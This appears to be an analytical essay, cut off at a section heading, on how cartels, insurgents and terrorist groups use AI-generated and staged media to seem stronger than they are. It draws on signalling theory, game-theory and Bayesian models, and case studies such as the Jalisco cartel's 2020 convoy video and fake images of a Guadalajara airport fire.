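# How violent non-state groups use generative AI to look stronger than they are

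## Violent groups, perceived strength and generative AI

On 22 February 2026, the day Mexican soldiers killed the leader of the Jalisco New Generation Cartel, social media users shared an image falsely showing an airliner burning at Guadalajara airport. The Mexican embassy in the United States said the image appeared to be AI-generated and that the airport had no record of such a fire, according to CFJC Today's *Fake and misleading images shared online amid Mexican cartel violence*.

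Insurgents, cartels and terrorist organisations all depend on what other people believe about their numbers, weapons and reach, and all have reasons to want people to overestimate them. Generative AI, meaning models that produce new text, images, audio or video from a prompt, lets a group fabricate evidence of its strength quickly and cheaply. Anyone who wants to help the group, or only to attract attention, can do the same. Associated Press (2026) reported that the university researchers who catalogued that week's false posts did not say who had made them. The airport image therefore shows what a bluff (a display meant to make a group seem stronger than it is) can look like, but it does not prove that the cartel was bluffing.

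### Insurgents, terrorists and cartels

A violent non-state group is an armed organisation outside state command. In *Violent Non-State Actors and National and International Security*, Williams (2008) distinguishes such groups from charities and campaigning networks by their use of violence. He excludes private military companies, which generally act on behalf of states.

Violent groups have different goals, so they want to look strong in different ways. Insurgents fight for control of a state or for a territory of their own. According to Williams, they try to strip the government of legitimacy and establish themselves as a workable alternative, typically by governing the areas they hold. They therefore benefit as much from looking permanent as from looking dangerous.

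A terrorist organisation builds its strategy on indiscriminate attacks against civilians. Gartenstein-Ross and Zenn (2017) argue in *Terrorists, Insurgents, Something Else* that most such organisations hope to provoke the state into overreacting against the community they claim to represent, then use the resulting support to grow into an insurgency. Williams ranks them as the weakest challengers to the state among the groups he surveys, so they depend more on appearing strong. Researchers consider the intended audience when they count terrorist acts. To be included in the Global Terrorism Database, a University of Maryland record of attacks, an act must meet two of three criteria, one of which is the intention to coerce, intimidate or send a message to people beyond the immediate victims (*Definition and nature of terrorism*).

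Cartels seek profit, and war with the state gets in the way. Some have fought the state anyway, and Gartenstein-Ross and Zenn name Los Zetas, a Mexican cartel, as an example. Williams adds that organised crime thrives on a weak state but has no interest in a collapsed one. A cartel therefore has to make rivals and residents fear it without frightening the government into sending in the army.

Real groups move between these types. The FARC, Colombia's largest guerrilla movement, began as a left-wing insurgency and became deeply involved in the cocaine trade. The Islamic State has been a terrorist network, an insurgency and something close to a government, sometimes all at once.

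### What strength consists of, and how much of it shows

Perceived strength is what an audience believes about a group's numbers, weapons, territory, reach and ability to keep fighting. Actual strength has several parts, and a group can have one without the others. *It Takes Two* (Cunningham, Gleditsch and Salehyan, 2009) covers 404 pairings of a government and a rebel group in civil wars since 1945. It rates each rebel group on central command, control of territory, and ability to mobilise fighters, obtain arms and win battles. Holding territory was almost unrelated to the ability to obtain arms or win battles, with correlations of −0.04 and −0.06 on a scale where 1 means that two things always rise together. Most rebel groups have some weakness to hide. Rebels had a firm hold on some territory in about 35 per cent of the observations and high fighting capacity in about 2 per cent, and they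 equalled or outmatched the government in only about 11 per cent.

How strong a group seems also depends on how far it can strike, how much money it has, and whether its leader is alive and in charge. Outsiders can observe some of these much better than others.

| Part of strength | What outsiders can often observe | What they mostly have to estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Fighters | Men seen together in one place, prisoners, the dead | Reserves and replacements |
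| Weapons | Arms used in attacks or captured | Stocks, ammunition, working order |
| Territory | Roadblocks, tax collection, places officials cannot enter | How long the group could hold on under attack |
| Reach | Where attacks happen | Whether distant attackers follow the group's orders |
| Money | An occasional ransom or seizure | Income and savings |
| Cohesion | Public splits and defections | Whether local commanders obey |
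| Living leadership | Dated recordings, confirmed deaths | Who really gives the orders |

In some wars, a group's capacity to mobilise fighters matters more than the number it has in the field. Chechen rebels fielded only a few thousand men at a time but could easily replace the dead, so *It Takes Two* rates mobilisation capacity instead of troop numbers. A photograph of a column of fighters cannot establish that capacity.

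Professional observers face the same gaps. The UN team that monitors al-Qaida and the Islamic State reported in its *Thirty-seventh report of the Analytical Support and Sanctions Monitoring Team* (2026) that JNIM, al-Qaida's affiliate in the Sahel region of Africa, was expanding the territory under its control. But the team had "lingering questions" about Sayf al-Adl, al-Qaida's de facto leader. A later UN estimate gave the Islamic State "up to 3,000" fighters in Syria, with no minimum, according to Security Council Report (2026), an organisation that follows the Council's work. Evidence about money emerges occasionally, as when the monitors traced a $50 million ransom from JNIM to al-Qaida's senior leadership, according to FDD's *The UN Monitoring Team's latest report* (2026).

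Outsiders often measure a group's reach with figures the group supplies. In July 2026 Amaq, an Islamic State media outlet, released an infographic claiming 587 attacks and 2,529 casualties across several countries in six months, according to HSToday's *MEMRI Report Highlights ISIS Claim of 587 Affiliate Attacks* (2026). Security Council Report's summary also describes the Islamic State's Sahel affiliate partly through its "claimed attacks". Amaq's totals may be accurate, but a group that can influence the count of its own attacks can look stronger without fake pictures.

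### Who is watching

Civilians who live under or near a group must decide whether to pay it, obey it, inform on it or flee. The stronger the group seems, the more sensible compliance looks, so the group needs fewer fighters to enforce its rules. Rival groups make a similar calculation when deciding whether to attack. Williams describes Mexican cartels fighting over border cities such as Tijuana because the cities are valuable smuggling points. A cartel that seems too strong to dislodge may keep such a city without a battle.

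Security forces that overestimate a group may guard the wrong places or hold back. In *After killing of top drug lord, cartels use fake news* (Gottesdiener and Eschenbacher, 2026), Jane Esberg of the University of Pennsylvania says that false reports of violence after the February killing in Mexico made it hard to establish what the security forces were facing. Foreign media also spread an exaggerated impression of a group's strength to people who cannot check it. Pablo Calderon of Northeastern University London says in the same article that organised crime had shifted the story from a successful military raid to chaos.

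Looking stronger may help a violent group win concessions from a government. Cunningham and his co-authors argue that governments have reason to accommodate rebels who can hurt them, but little reason to offer weak ones anything. Their statistics fit this argument, since wars against rebels stronger than the government ended at about three times the rate of wars against weaker rebels. Where rebels firmly held territory, wars ended at only about 60 per cent of the rate elsewhere. The researchers attribute this to such groups being too secure to destroy but too weak to force a deal. A group may therefore gain more in negotiations by looking dangerous than by looking entrenched. Applying these findings to bluffing requires an inference, however, because the data measure rebels' actual strength, and a bluff works only if officials act on perceived strength.

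Recruits and donors want to back a cause with a future. A former US National Security Agency researcher told Klepper (2025), in *Making nightmares into reality*, that AI helps even a small group without much money to make an impact. But *The Pandemonium Narrative and Its Limits*, Broekaert and Clarke's study of the Islamic State's use of AI, found little evidence that AI-made propaganda and translation had enlarged the group's audience or brought in more recruits.

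### What the generators do

Older AI systems mostly sort things or make predictions. Generative models learn from very large collections of data and then produce something new (Nelu, 2024, *Exploitation of Generative AI by Terrorist Groups*). An image generator can turn a written description into a picture or alter a photograph the user supplies. Malashenko (2026), in *Image Of Buildings On Fire Is NOT Real Photo Of Puerto Vallarta*, reported that somebody had used AI to add fires to buildings in what looked like a Google Earth view of the Mexican resort. Video generators make moving clips from a description or a still picture, often with matching sound. Voice generators read a text aloud in an invented voice or one copied from recordings.

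Klepper reports, citing SITE Intelligence Group, a firm that tracks extremists, that the Islamic State has made fake recordings of its own leaders reciting scripture. In principle, copying voices this way could also make a dead or missing commander seem to be giving orders, though reciting scripture falls well short of that.

An image generator needs no record of the event it depicts. It produces something that resembles the burning aircraft in its training data, so the picture can be convincing overall even when its details are wrong. One picture of a burning airliner from the same Sunday in February had writing on the boarding stairs in no recognisable language and showed a person standing calmly within a few feet of the flames (Mesa, 2026, *Plane Fire Image After Mexican Army Killed Cartel Leader Is AI-Generated*). Newer generators make fewer such mistakes.

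A developer's options for dealing with misuse depend largely on where the model runs. A hosted service runs the model on the company's computers, so the company can refuse a request, log it or close the user's account. With an open-weight model, anyone can download the weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, and run the model on their own machine. Broekaert and Clarke point out that users can modify such a model until it no longer refuses requests, and that their prompts never pass through the developer's systems. They consider locally run models often much weaker than the best commercial ones, but find little comfort in this because many of the tasks that interest terrorists do not require the best models. The same is largely true of making a picture that most people will see for a few seconds on a phone.

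### Synthetic, staged and recycled

Synthetic media are images, audio or video that generative AI has produced wholly or in part. Partly synthetic media are easy to overlook. After a Learjet crashed in Palm Beach, Florida, on 1 November 2026, a sharp picture of the wreck went viral. Lead Stories' *AI-Enhanced Image NOT Actual Photo Of Learjet Crash In Florida* (2026) reports that somebody had apparently edited the picture with AI tools, and that it left out a wing visible in real footage.

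Staged footage is a real recording of a scene the group arranged for the camera, such as a convoy that drives past twice to look twice as long. Recycled footage is also real, but whoever posts it gives it a false time, place or author. Researchers told Gottesdiener and Eschenbacher that Mexican criminal groups had traditionally relied on recycled footage, reposting cartel videos from earlier years or violent images from distant wars.

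The older method of putting a false caption on real footage can still draw more views than AI-generated video. In *Videos de un avión derribado y un edificio en llamas desinforman*, Martínez Martínez (September 2026) checked two videos that supposedly showed Iranian strikes on Israel. The first, an AI-generated video of a crashed US Air Force plane in a Tel Aviv street, had 19,000 views on X. The second, a genuine recording of two burning towers in Dubai, had more than 766,000. Two videos are too few to show which kind of falsehood audiences prefer.

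Software that looks for traces of AI should pass the Dubai clip as genuine, because the footage is real. Fact-checkers can expose the falsehood only by finding the original, with its date and place. A staged convoy has no earlier original to find, so they need to know the road and the group to judge it.

### Where the subject stops

A UN official told the Security Council in August 2026 that terrorist groups were exploiting advances in AI (UN, 2026). These uses include much more than making groups look stronger. Nelu discusses chatbots that could draw in potential recruits by tailoring answers to their interests. Broekaert and Clarke describe an 18-year-old arrested in Vienna in April 2025 whose ChatGPT logs contained queries about explosives. Klepper mentions criminals who use synthetic audio and video to impersonate business leaders and officials and gain access to sensitive networks.

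All of these fall outside the subject here because they would add to what a group can do or own. Exaggerating strength changes only what people believe about the group, which has the same fighters and rifles after a picture circulates as before. Propaganda aimed at recruits is relevant only where it inflates the group's numbers, weapons, victories or reach.

People outside the group may also make the content. Broekaert and Clarke distinguish the Islamic State's official media arms, which issue its own claims, from its supporter network, the accounts that promote it without proven orders to do so. They first saw AI-generated images being used by supporters, in or around 2023, and an image made by a supporter is weak evidence of what the organisation's leaders wanted people to believe.

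## Why weak groups bluff, and what cheap forgery changes

Violent groups had reasons to exaggerate their strength long before image generators existed, and scholars have studied those reasons since the 1960s. Thomas Thornton's 1964 chapter *Terror as a Weapon of Political Agitation* identified five immediate aims of terrorists, which *The Strategies of Terrorism*, by Kydd and Walter, lists as building morale, advertising, disorienting the population, eliminating opposing forces and provoking the authorities. Physical damage by itself can only eliminate opposing forces, while the other four aims depend on how people react.

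Crenshaw (1981) argues in *The Causes of Terrorism* that the victims of an attack matter little to terrorists in themselves, but stand for a larger audience whose reaction the group wants. She assumes that a terrorist organisation chooses violence rationally, as a means to a political end. She also describes the organisation as typically a small elite acting for people it has not consulted, while most of the population is passive.

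*Terrorism, Signaling, and Suicide Attack* (Hoffman and McCormick, 2004) describes a paradox in which terrorists succeed only if they look strong enough to frighten their enemies or attract supporters, but are seldom that strong. If they were, they would impose their will directly, on the battlefield or at the negotiating table. They therefore choose targets, tactics and timing that make them seem more capable than they are, while hiding their membership, location and resources. People who know little else about a group use its violence as a rough measure of its size and prospects.

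Hoffman and McCormick add that a bluff can make a weak group stronger as well as delay its defeat. Most of the people a group claims to represent will back whichever side seems likely to win, and an obscure group seems unlikely to win. If enough of them overestimate the group's strength, their support makes it as strong as they had thought.

Maintaining the illusion of strength with real attacks is dangerous. A group that stops attacking drops out of the news and starts to lose political influence, but each attack makes the group easier for the police to find. Hoffman and McCormick describe groups as caught between these two threats to their survival. Forgery offers a partial escape, because a group can attract attention with an invented convoy without moving a truck or leaving its hiding place.

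### Costly signals and cheap talk

The government and the population know that the group has reasons to lie, so they give little weight to its word alone. Kydd and Walter point out that if al-Qaida had told the United States on 10 September 2001 that it would kill 3,000 Americans unless American troops left Saudi Arabia, the threat might have caused concern, but it would not have had nearly the effect of the attacks. They use the term "cheap talk" for such statements, which a liar can make as easily as an honest speaker. When the two sides have opposed interests, cheap talk should not change anyone's mind.

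A costly signal is a display that a weak group lacks the resources to imitate, which makes it evidence of strength. The idea comes largely from economics. In *Job Market Signaling* (1973), Michael Spence considered employers who cannot observe how able an applicant is. If studying is easier for able people, a diploma can identify them even when the course has taught them nothing useful. A diploma that was equally hard for everyone to earn would not help employers identify able applicants, however expensive it was.

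The sociologist Diego Gambetta applied this reasoning to criminals in *Codes of the Underworld* (2009). Criminals need to know whom to trust and whom to fear, but they cannot ask a court or a licensing body. A gang may ask a recruit to commit a serious crime because an undercover police officer would probably have to refuse. Gambetta also examined signals that are easy to copy, such as names and insignia. These can remain informative if their owners punish impostors, because copying then carries a risk.

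Suppose a reputation for strength is worth 10 points to any violent group. The effort and risk of a real show of force, such as driving a column of armed vehicles through a town, amount to 2 points for a strong group. They amount to 15 for a weak group, which must find the vehicles, pull fighters away from other work and risk losing them all in a single raid. The strong group gains 8 points overall, while the weak group would lose 5 and so stays at home. Residents who see the column can therefore reasonably conclude that the group is strong.

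A parade distinguishes the strong group from the weak one only while the reward for looking strong lies between their two costs of parading. If a reputation for strength were worth 20, the weak group would gain 5 by parading too, and observers could no longer use the parade to tell the groups apart.

Forgery lowers the weak group's cost without changing the reward. If the group can make a convincing video of the same column for 1, and nobody ever finds out, it gains 9, which is more than the strong group earns from the real column. The column on the road is still a costly signal to people standing beside it, but video of a column becomes cheap talk.

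Some signals are much harder to forge because the intended audience can check them. On 23 October 1983 suicide bombers in Beirut killed 241 American and 58 French servicemen, and within four months all the peacekeeping forces had left Lebanon, as Hoffman and McCormick recount. A fabricated attack on a barracks could not have had that effect, since both governments could check how many of their soldiers had died.

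### Attacks as evidence of resources

Economists turned this into formal models in the 1990s. Lapan and Sandler (1993), in *Terrorism and signalling*, study a government that does not know how many resources its opponent has. Sandler and Arce (2003) summarise the model in *Terrorism & game theory*. If the government did know, it would concede at once to a group that could eventually force it to, and a group too weak to win would either give up or spend everything on its opening attacks.

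In the model, the government judges the group from a first round of attacks, then decides whether to concede or resist. A weak group can attack heavily at the start to try to pass for a strong one, but if the government is unconvinced, the group has less left for the second round. The government can do better by conceding to any group whose first attacks exceed a certain threshold than by never conceding. Lapan and Sandler call this outcome partial pooling, because some weak groups act like strong ones and the government cannot always tell them apart. It will sometimes concede to a weak group and regret it. Sandler and Arce explain that good intelligence is valuable because it makes that regret less likely.

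Overgaard (1994), in *The Scale of Terrorist Attacks as a Signal of Resources*, starts from the same uncertainty but looks at retaliation. In this model, the government retaliates less severely against a group it thinks has large resources, so a group wants to appear well resourced. Groups with large resources must attack on a bigger scale than they otherwise would to distinguish themselves from weaker groups. Overgaard also finds outcomes in which the government learns nothing about resources from the attacks and softens its response anyway. In both cases, the government is worse off than if it knew the group's actual resources.

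Overgaard's result implies that the possibility of imitation can make strong groups more violent even if no weak group imitates them. Easy forgery could have the same effect. If audiences stop trusting video of vehicles and weapons, a group with real resources may turn to larger attacks, whose effects outsiders can confirm. This is a deduction from a model that predates generative AI by three decades, and a strong group might find a less deadly way to prove its strength.

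In both models the group spends resources on the signal, so a bluff leaves it weaker for the next round. An AI-generated video uses almost no resources. But both models concern attacks on a government that can count its own losses. Forgery can mislead officials more easily about things that are harder to check, such as a group's reserves, weapon stocks or hold on a remote district.

### Attrition, intimidation and outbidding

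Kydd and Walter connect these models to the strategies of actual campaigns. They identify five strategies, classified by whether an audience is uncertain about power, resolve or trustworthiness, and by whether that audience is the enemy government or the group's own population. Provocation and spoiling make people distrust a government or its negotiating partners. The other three, attrition, intimidation and outbidding, depend on convincing somebody that the group is powerful or determined, so a bluff about strength could serve them most directly.

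In a campaign of attrition, a group tries to persuade a government that resisting will do it more harm than giving in. The more damage the group has done, the more believable its threats of further damage become. A forged attack is unlikely to fool the government, which usually knows what it has lost, but it may fool voters. Kydd and Walter argue that citizens of democracies, frightened by media reports, are more likely to demand an end to attacks. A false report could therefore put pressure on ministers who know it is false.

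A group that uses intimidation tries to convince civilians that it can punish disobedience and that the government cannot stop it. Kydd and Walter cite the Algerian civil war of the 1990s, when Islamist guerrillas massacred thousands of people they suspected of switching sides. The massacres were especially common in villages that the rebels had once firmly controlled and the army was trying to retake. Residents there usually wanted to support whoever could protect them, but they could not tell who that would be.

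People in contested districts urgently need to estimate each side's strength but have little information to go on. A video of fighters on the next road could change what they do. Kydd and Walter argue that intimidation reveals nothing new where one side is plainly in control, because everyone already knows who is in charge. If so, forged strength should matter most in contested districts and least where residents can see who is running the checkpoint.

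Outbidding happens when groups compete to lead a population that is unsure which of them would represent it best. Each group uses violence to show that it is more committed than its rivals. Kydd and Walter give the example of Peru, where several left-wing groups sought to represent the poor and indigenous population in the 1970s. When the military handed power to an elected government in 1980, Shining Path set itself apart from the groups that chose elections by taking up arms.

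Kydd and Walter give several reasons why a population might reward the more militant group. A negotiator who rejects bad offers can get better ones. If the enemy will never compromise, conflict is coming anyway, and it is better to have determined leaders. People also fear that leaders who gain office will be tempted to sell out. An attack made to win this support is meant for an audience at home, and may not be designed to win a concession from the enemy.

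An attack meant to outbid rivals is supposed to prove that the group will make sacrifices for the cause. A forged attack doesn't prove this, so it works only on people who believe the sacrifice was real. Rivals are well placed to expose the forgery because they may know the area and the people involved, and they gain supporters if the group loses credibility. Competition therefore gives each group more reason to exaggerate and more reason to catch others doing it.

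Hoffman and McCormick suspect that terrorists may find it easier to fool their friends than their enemies. Supporters want to believe the group is strong, while opponents want to discount its strength. That would make bluffs more useful for recruiting and outbidding than for attrition. Opponents may also be surprised if the group later becomes as strong as it once pretended to be.

### When a forgery pays

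The earlier example assumed that nobody would discover the forgery. Suppose instead that an exposed fake earns the group nothing and costs it 5 in lost credibility. Call the chance of exposure q. The weak group pays 1 to make the fake in any case, earns 10 if the fake survives and loses 5 if it does not. On average it gains from faking when

10(1 − q) − 5q − 1 > 0

This simplifies to 9 − 15q > 0, so faking benefits the group whenever q is below 0.6. A weak group can therefore gain even if the public discovers more than half of its fakes. If the public discovers 55 per cent of them, the group gains 0.75 per fake on average.

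The general form of the condition shows which changes matter. If B is the reward, c the cost of making the fake and L the loss on exposure, faking pays when

q < (B − c) / (B + L)

Suppose that groups once had to hire trucks and film a staged convoy to deceive people, at a cost of 6. Faking would then have been worthwhile only when q, the risk of exposure, was below 4/15, or about 0.27. Cutting the cost from 6 to 1 more than doubles that limit, to 0.6. Cutting it from 1 to nothing raises the limit only to 0.67. Once fakes are cheap, making them cheaper changes little, and the group's decision depends mainly on how likely exposure is and how much it hurts.

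A strong group has less use for forgery. It gets 8 from displaying a real convoy, and a fake does better only if 9 − 15q > 8, which requires the chance of exposure, q, to be below about 0.07.

A fake counts as exposed here only when the people it was meant to impress learn the truth. A fact-check in a national newspaper does not lower the group's standing in a village where nobody reads it, so the same forgery can have a low q for one audience and a high q for another.

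There is some evidence that violent groups switch tactics when one becomes harder, though it concerns attacks. Sandler and Arce report that after airports installed metal detectors in January 1973, terrorists immediately switched from hijacking aircraft to kidnapping. They also describe a 1987 model of hostage negotiations in which discovered bluffs, meaning threats that the hostage-takers failed to carry out, affect the length of the incident and the bargain reached. Neither finding shows how much credibility a group loses over a fake video. The 5 in the example is a guess, and the groups themselves may not know the real figure.

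### What audiences should believe

The reward for a fake depends on how much people believe what they see, and a rational audience would become more skeptical as forgery became more common. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability given new evidence, shows by how much.

Suppose that 20 of 100 violent groups are strong and 80 are weak. An observer who knows only this should give any one group a 20 per cent chance of being strong. Suppose also that 90 per cent of the strong groups, or 18, release footage of a large armed force. If 10 per cent of the weak groups, or 8, release similar footage, then 18 of the 26 groups with footage are strong, and seeing a group's footage should raise the observer's estimate to 69 per cent. If 60 per cent of the weak groups, or 48, release it, then only 18 of 66 are strong, and the estimate should rise to just 27 per cent.

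The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable a piece of evidence is if a group is strong than if it is weak. The footage has a ratio of 9 in the first case (90 divided by 10) and 1.5 in the second (90 divided by 60). At a ratio of 1, it would give no information about the group's strength.

| Weak groups that release such footage | Belief that a group with footage is strong | Belief that a group without footage is strong |
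|---|---|---|
| 10% | 69% | 3% |
| 30% | 43% | 3% |
| 60% | 27% | 6% |
| 90% | 20% | 20% |

The last column helps explain why forgery might spread. As long as most strong groups release footage, a group that releases none looks weak, so even a cautious group may feel it has to publish something.

Audiences misjudge groups' strength overall when they misjudge how common forgery is. Inflation, meaning a general overestimate of strength, occurs when they think forgery is rarer than it is. If 60 per cent of weak groups release false footage but viewers assume that only 10 per cent do, viewers will give each group with footage a 69 per cent chance of being strong, when the correct figure is 27 per cent. Across all 100 groups, including those with no footage, their average estimate would be about 47 per cent, although only 20 per cent are strong.

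If viewers know how often weak groups forge footage, they do not overestimate groups in general. On average, they put the chance that a group is strong at 20 per cent, however many weak groups forge. But they cannot tell which groups are forging, so weak groups gain credibility at the expense of strong ones. Real footage from a strong group would once have raised viewers' estimate for that group to 69 per cent, but now raises it to only 27 per cent.

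Forgery also becomes less worthwhile as audiences learn. Suppose a group's reward is proportional to the audience's belief in its strength, so that a 69 per cent belief is worth 6.9 and a 27 per cent belief is worth 2.7. Suppose also, for simplicity, that a group which releases nothing earns nothing. With the same production cost and penalty as before, faking is worthwhile at the higher level of belief when q is below about 0.5, and at the lower level only when q is below about 0.22. As more groups forge and audiences notice, fewer groups should find it worthwhile.

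Bluffs should therefore work best just after a new tool makes forgery common, before audiences realise it, and work less well as people learn. Audiences can also overcorrect. If they come to think that 90 per cent of weak groups forge when only 10 per cent do, genuine footage will not change their view of a group's strength at all, and they will underestimate strong groups.

### Audiences that learn slowly or not at all

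The gap shrinks only if people find out that earlier footage was false, and a successful bluff can prevent this. A shopkeeper who pays protection money after seeing a video never discovers whether the group could have punished a refusal. The people likely to find out are those the video did not convince. Fact-checkers can correct particular images, but the public may still not know how many other fakes have gone undetected.

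Committed supporters may not revise their beliefs even when they have the facts. If they want to think the group is powerful, as Hoffman and McCormick suggest, they can dismiss each exposed fake as an enemy smear or an honest mistake, and never change their estimate of how often the group lies. Officials determined not to be fooled can make the opposite mistake and treat every video as worthless, including one that shows a real build-up.

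An audience that correctly allows for forgery may still change its behaviour after seeing footage. Suppose a shopkeeper would lose 100 by refusing a strong group and 25 by paying it, and a weak group could do nothing. Paying is the better choice whenever the chance that the group is strong exceeds 25 per cent. Before seeing any footage, the shopkeeper puts the chance at 20 per cent and refuses. After seeing footage and allowing for the fact that 60 per cent of weak groups forge it, the shopkeeper puts the chance at 27 per cent and pays. The small rise is enough because refusing a strong group would lose four times as much as paying.

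Fear may not depend on belief as much as these calculations assume. Maurice Tugwell sees propaganda and terrorism as alike in trying to influence a mass audience for the sponsor's benefit, but he treats terror as having the single purpose of inducing fear. People can fear something they know is unlikely. Kydd and Walter cite the political scientist John Mueller's estimate that the average American was about as likely to be a victim of a terrorist attack as to be struck by lightning, yet they still advise governments to guard against people's tendency to overreact. An image of a burning airport may frighten a viewer who suspects it is fake, and Bayes' rule doesn't account for that reaction.

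### Panics that pay before exposure

The condition that q must be below 0.6 assumes that an exposed fake earns nothing. That assumption fits a long campaign for recruits or concessions much better than an emergency, when people may have to act before anyone can check. If a false report of roadblocks keeps police in their barracks for an afternoon, the group still benefits from the delay even if the report is corrected that evening.

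Suppose a group gains 4 of its 10 before exposure. The condition becomes 10(1 − q) + 4q − 5q − 1 > 0, or 9 − 11q > 0, and faking is worthwhile when q is below about 0.82. If the group gains 6, the condition is 9 − 9q > 0, which holds unless exposure is certain. In a crisis, then, detection helps only if it is fast enough to reduce what the group gains beforehand, and software that reliably identifies a fake a day later would leave the incentive almost intact.

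The penalty for bluffing may also be smaller in a crisis, because a group that expects to lose its leader or its territory within days has less reason to protect its future credibility. The false picture of the burning airliner at Guadalajara, whoever made it, could have an immediate effect even if it did not survive scrutiny. An outsider looking for attention would have even less to lose than a cartel.

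### Reputation as a reason not to lie

Some groups benefit from being believed. *The Bomber Who Calls Ahead* (Brown, 2015) examines insurgent and terrorist groups that warn governments of the time and place of an attack. Governments often believe these warnings and respond with emergency measures that disrupt the economy, so a credible group can cause serious disruption with a telephone call. If it becomes known for inventing attacks, officials may begin to ignore its calls.

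In the model, a group with a record of accurate claims has a larger L, its loss if exposed. If L is 20 instead of 5, faking is worthwhile only when q is below 9/30, or 0.3. The group with the best record has the most to lose from a forged claim, but that record would also make its forgery the most convincing.

An anonymous supporter has no record to protect, so L is zero and faking is worthwhile until q reaches 0.9. Because generative AI is cheap, the supporter can also try repeatedly. If each of twenty fakes has a 90 per cent chance of exposure, and the outcomes are independent, there is still an 88 per cent chance that at least one survives. Unlike a group's official media arm, the supporter can abandon the account and avoid answering for the fakes that are exposed.

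If so, AI-made exaggeration should appear among supporters earlier and more often than in official releases. This fits Broekaert and Clarke's observation that, in the case of the Islamic State, supporters were the first to use AI-generated images. That pattern could have other causes, such as supporters being more numerous or having more free time. A group also cannot rely on being seen as separate from its supporters, because an audience that does not distinguish official outlets from enthusiasts may blame the group for what both publish.

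### The danger of looking strong

A successful bluff can still harm the group that makes it. In Overgaard's model, a government that believes a group has large resources retaliates more gently. *Rational Overreaction to Terrorism* (Spaniel, 2019) reaches nearly the opposite conclusion. In its model, the government does not know how sympathetic the terrorists' audience is to their cause. Weaker groups sometimes attack to appear strong, and governments sometimes respond with large-scale operations to keep weak groups from bluffing freely, even though they know they may be overreacting.

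The response to a group's show of strength may depend partly on the government's stake in the dispute. Kydd and Walter argue that states often give in to terrorists when only peripheral interests are at risk, but rarely when important ones are. The United States withdrew from Lebanon after the Beirut bombing because it had little interest in staying. Al-Qaida showed more strength in the September 11 attacks, but those attacks led to war, with the United States invading Afghanistan and Iraq.

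Some groups want a harsh government response because it can bring them support, so provoking one is among the benefits of a bluff. Kydd and Walter believe that the Basque separatist group ETA sought such a response in Spain. Spaniel likewise describes terrorists who mobilise more of their audience because the government deploys massive countermeasures.

For a cartel, which needs to keep the army away, a crackdown usually counts as a loss. If a crackdown with a loss of 6 follows whenever people believe the fake, and none follows when they don't, the condition becomes (10 − 6)(1 − q) − 5q − 1 > 0. Faking is then worthwhile only when q, the chance of exposure, is below one third. If the loss from the crackdown is 9 or more, faking isn't worthwhile even when exposure is impossible. A cartel may be able to frighten a rival privately with a real display of weapons, but a video it posts publicly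 also reaches the soldiers and ministers it would rather not alarm.

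## How groups exaggerated their strength before generative AI

Long before generative AI, violent groups staged parades, passed off old footage as new, claimed attacks that other people had carried out, overstated enemy losses and published large amounts of their own media online. What generative AI adds depends on how much these methods could achieve and what they required.

### The Jalisco cartel's convoy

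In mid-July 2020 the Jalisco New Generation Cartel (CJNG) risked alarming the government with a public show of force. Mexico News Daily's *Cartel demonstrates its firepower with video showing convoy of armored vehicles* describes a two-minute video of some 75 masked gunmen in military fatigues beside about 20 armoured vehicles on a dirt road. The vehicles, some with gun turrets, carried the cartel's initials and the words "special forces" or "elite group". The men shouted that they were the people of "señor Mencho", Nemesio Oseguera, then the cartel's leader, and one man fired repeatedly into the air.

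El Universal, a Mexican newspaper, listed the weapons, roughly one for each man on screen: an anti-aircraft gun, nine belt-fed machine guns, ten .50-calibre sniper rifles, six grenade launchers and 54 assault rifles.

The timing suited several audiences. The video came out around Oseguera's birthday, while President Andrés Manuel López Obrador was visiting Jalisco. Three weeks earlier, gunmen had tried to kill Mexico City's police chief, Omar García Harfuch, an attack he blamed on the cartel. Mexican authorities suggested that the parade may also have been a response to the head of the Santa Rosa de Lima Cartel, which was fighting the CJNG for the state of Guanajuato. He had said in June that he might ally himself with the Sinaloa Cartel.

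In *The Propaganda War of the CJNG and AMLO*, Weisz (2021) argues that the government was the main target. López Obrador had promised "hugs and not bullets", so a cartel that looked ready for war could make any operation against it politically damaging. Falko Ernst of the International Crisis Group, a conflict research organisation, wrote on Twitter that the video was mainly meant to protect the status quo while federal officials decided how to deal with the cartel.

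Security Minister Alfonso Durazo replied that analysts were checking the video's authenticity and date. He said that, whatever they found, no criminal group could successfully defy federal forces, "much less with this staged event". The government then concluded that the video was filmed near the border of Jalisco and Guanajuato, although some social media users had said it was filmed on the Pacific coast. It also found evidence of military-style training. Defence Minister Luis Cresencio Sandoval said the men belonged to an elite unit that the cartel had formed in 2019.

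The video was therefore staged, but the men, weapons and vehicles in it were real. It was good evidence that the cartel could assemble them in one place, which a weak gang could not have done. It was much poorer evidence of how they would fight. According to El Universal, the government linked the unit to a deadly attack on local police in December 2019, but said the unit had apparently never used the armoured vehicles in combat or attacked federal forces.

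A viewer could also have mistaken the column for a sample of a much larger army. Sandoval said the unit was the only one of its kind and normally worked in smaller groups across three states. If he was right, the video may have shown a large part of the cartel's best-equipped force. The column was not unusually long either. The security analyst Alejandro Hope recalled cartel videos with as many as 60 armoured vehicles and 100 to 150 gunmen, and considered the Zetas, an older cartel, more intimidating. Ernst thought the new element was the production quality.

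The cartel behind the parade also had real strength, which it used the following spring. Weisz describes how it besieged the town of Aguililla, in the state of Michoacán, for months and attacked state police nearby with explosive-carrying drones, injuring two officers. When videos showed a convoy of armoured vehicles entering the town, the state's security secretary said the scenes came from Teocaltiche, in Jalisco. After a week of reports of violence, he acknowledged that there had been gunfights in Aguililla.

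### Filmed men near Mexico City

Cartels still make such videos with real men and guns, although image generators are now widely available. *CJNG propaganda knocks at Mexico City's door again* (Ferri, 2026) examines four clips attributed to a branch of the Jalisco cartel and released between 27 December 2025 and mid-July 2026. In each, one man reads from a phone while the others stay silent. A drone hovers over the group in the first clip, and the second, from 1 March, shows more than 20 hooded, heavily armed figures.

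The speakers condemn extortion, accuse others of usurping the cartel's name and announce "cleanups" of local gangs. Ferri reads the clips as a territorial push, first into three municipalities in Morelos, the state south of the capital, and later into three southern boroughs of Mexico City. Yet all four seem to come from the same rural property. They show that the faction has at least 20 armed men and a safe place to film, but not that it controls, or has even entered, any of the places it names. Three of the clips use tighter shots, so viewers cannot tell whether more men stand outside the frame.

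Authorities in the capital are studying the videos but avoid expressing alarm. That caution seems reasonable, because a faction might release the same footage whether it was about to invade or hoped local gangs would give way without a fight.

### Banners and borrowed names

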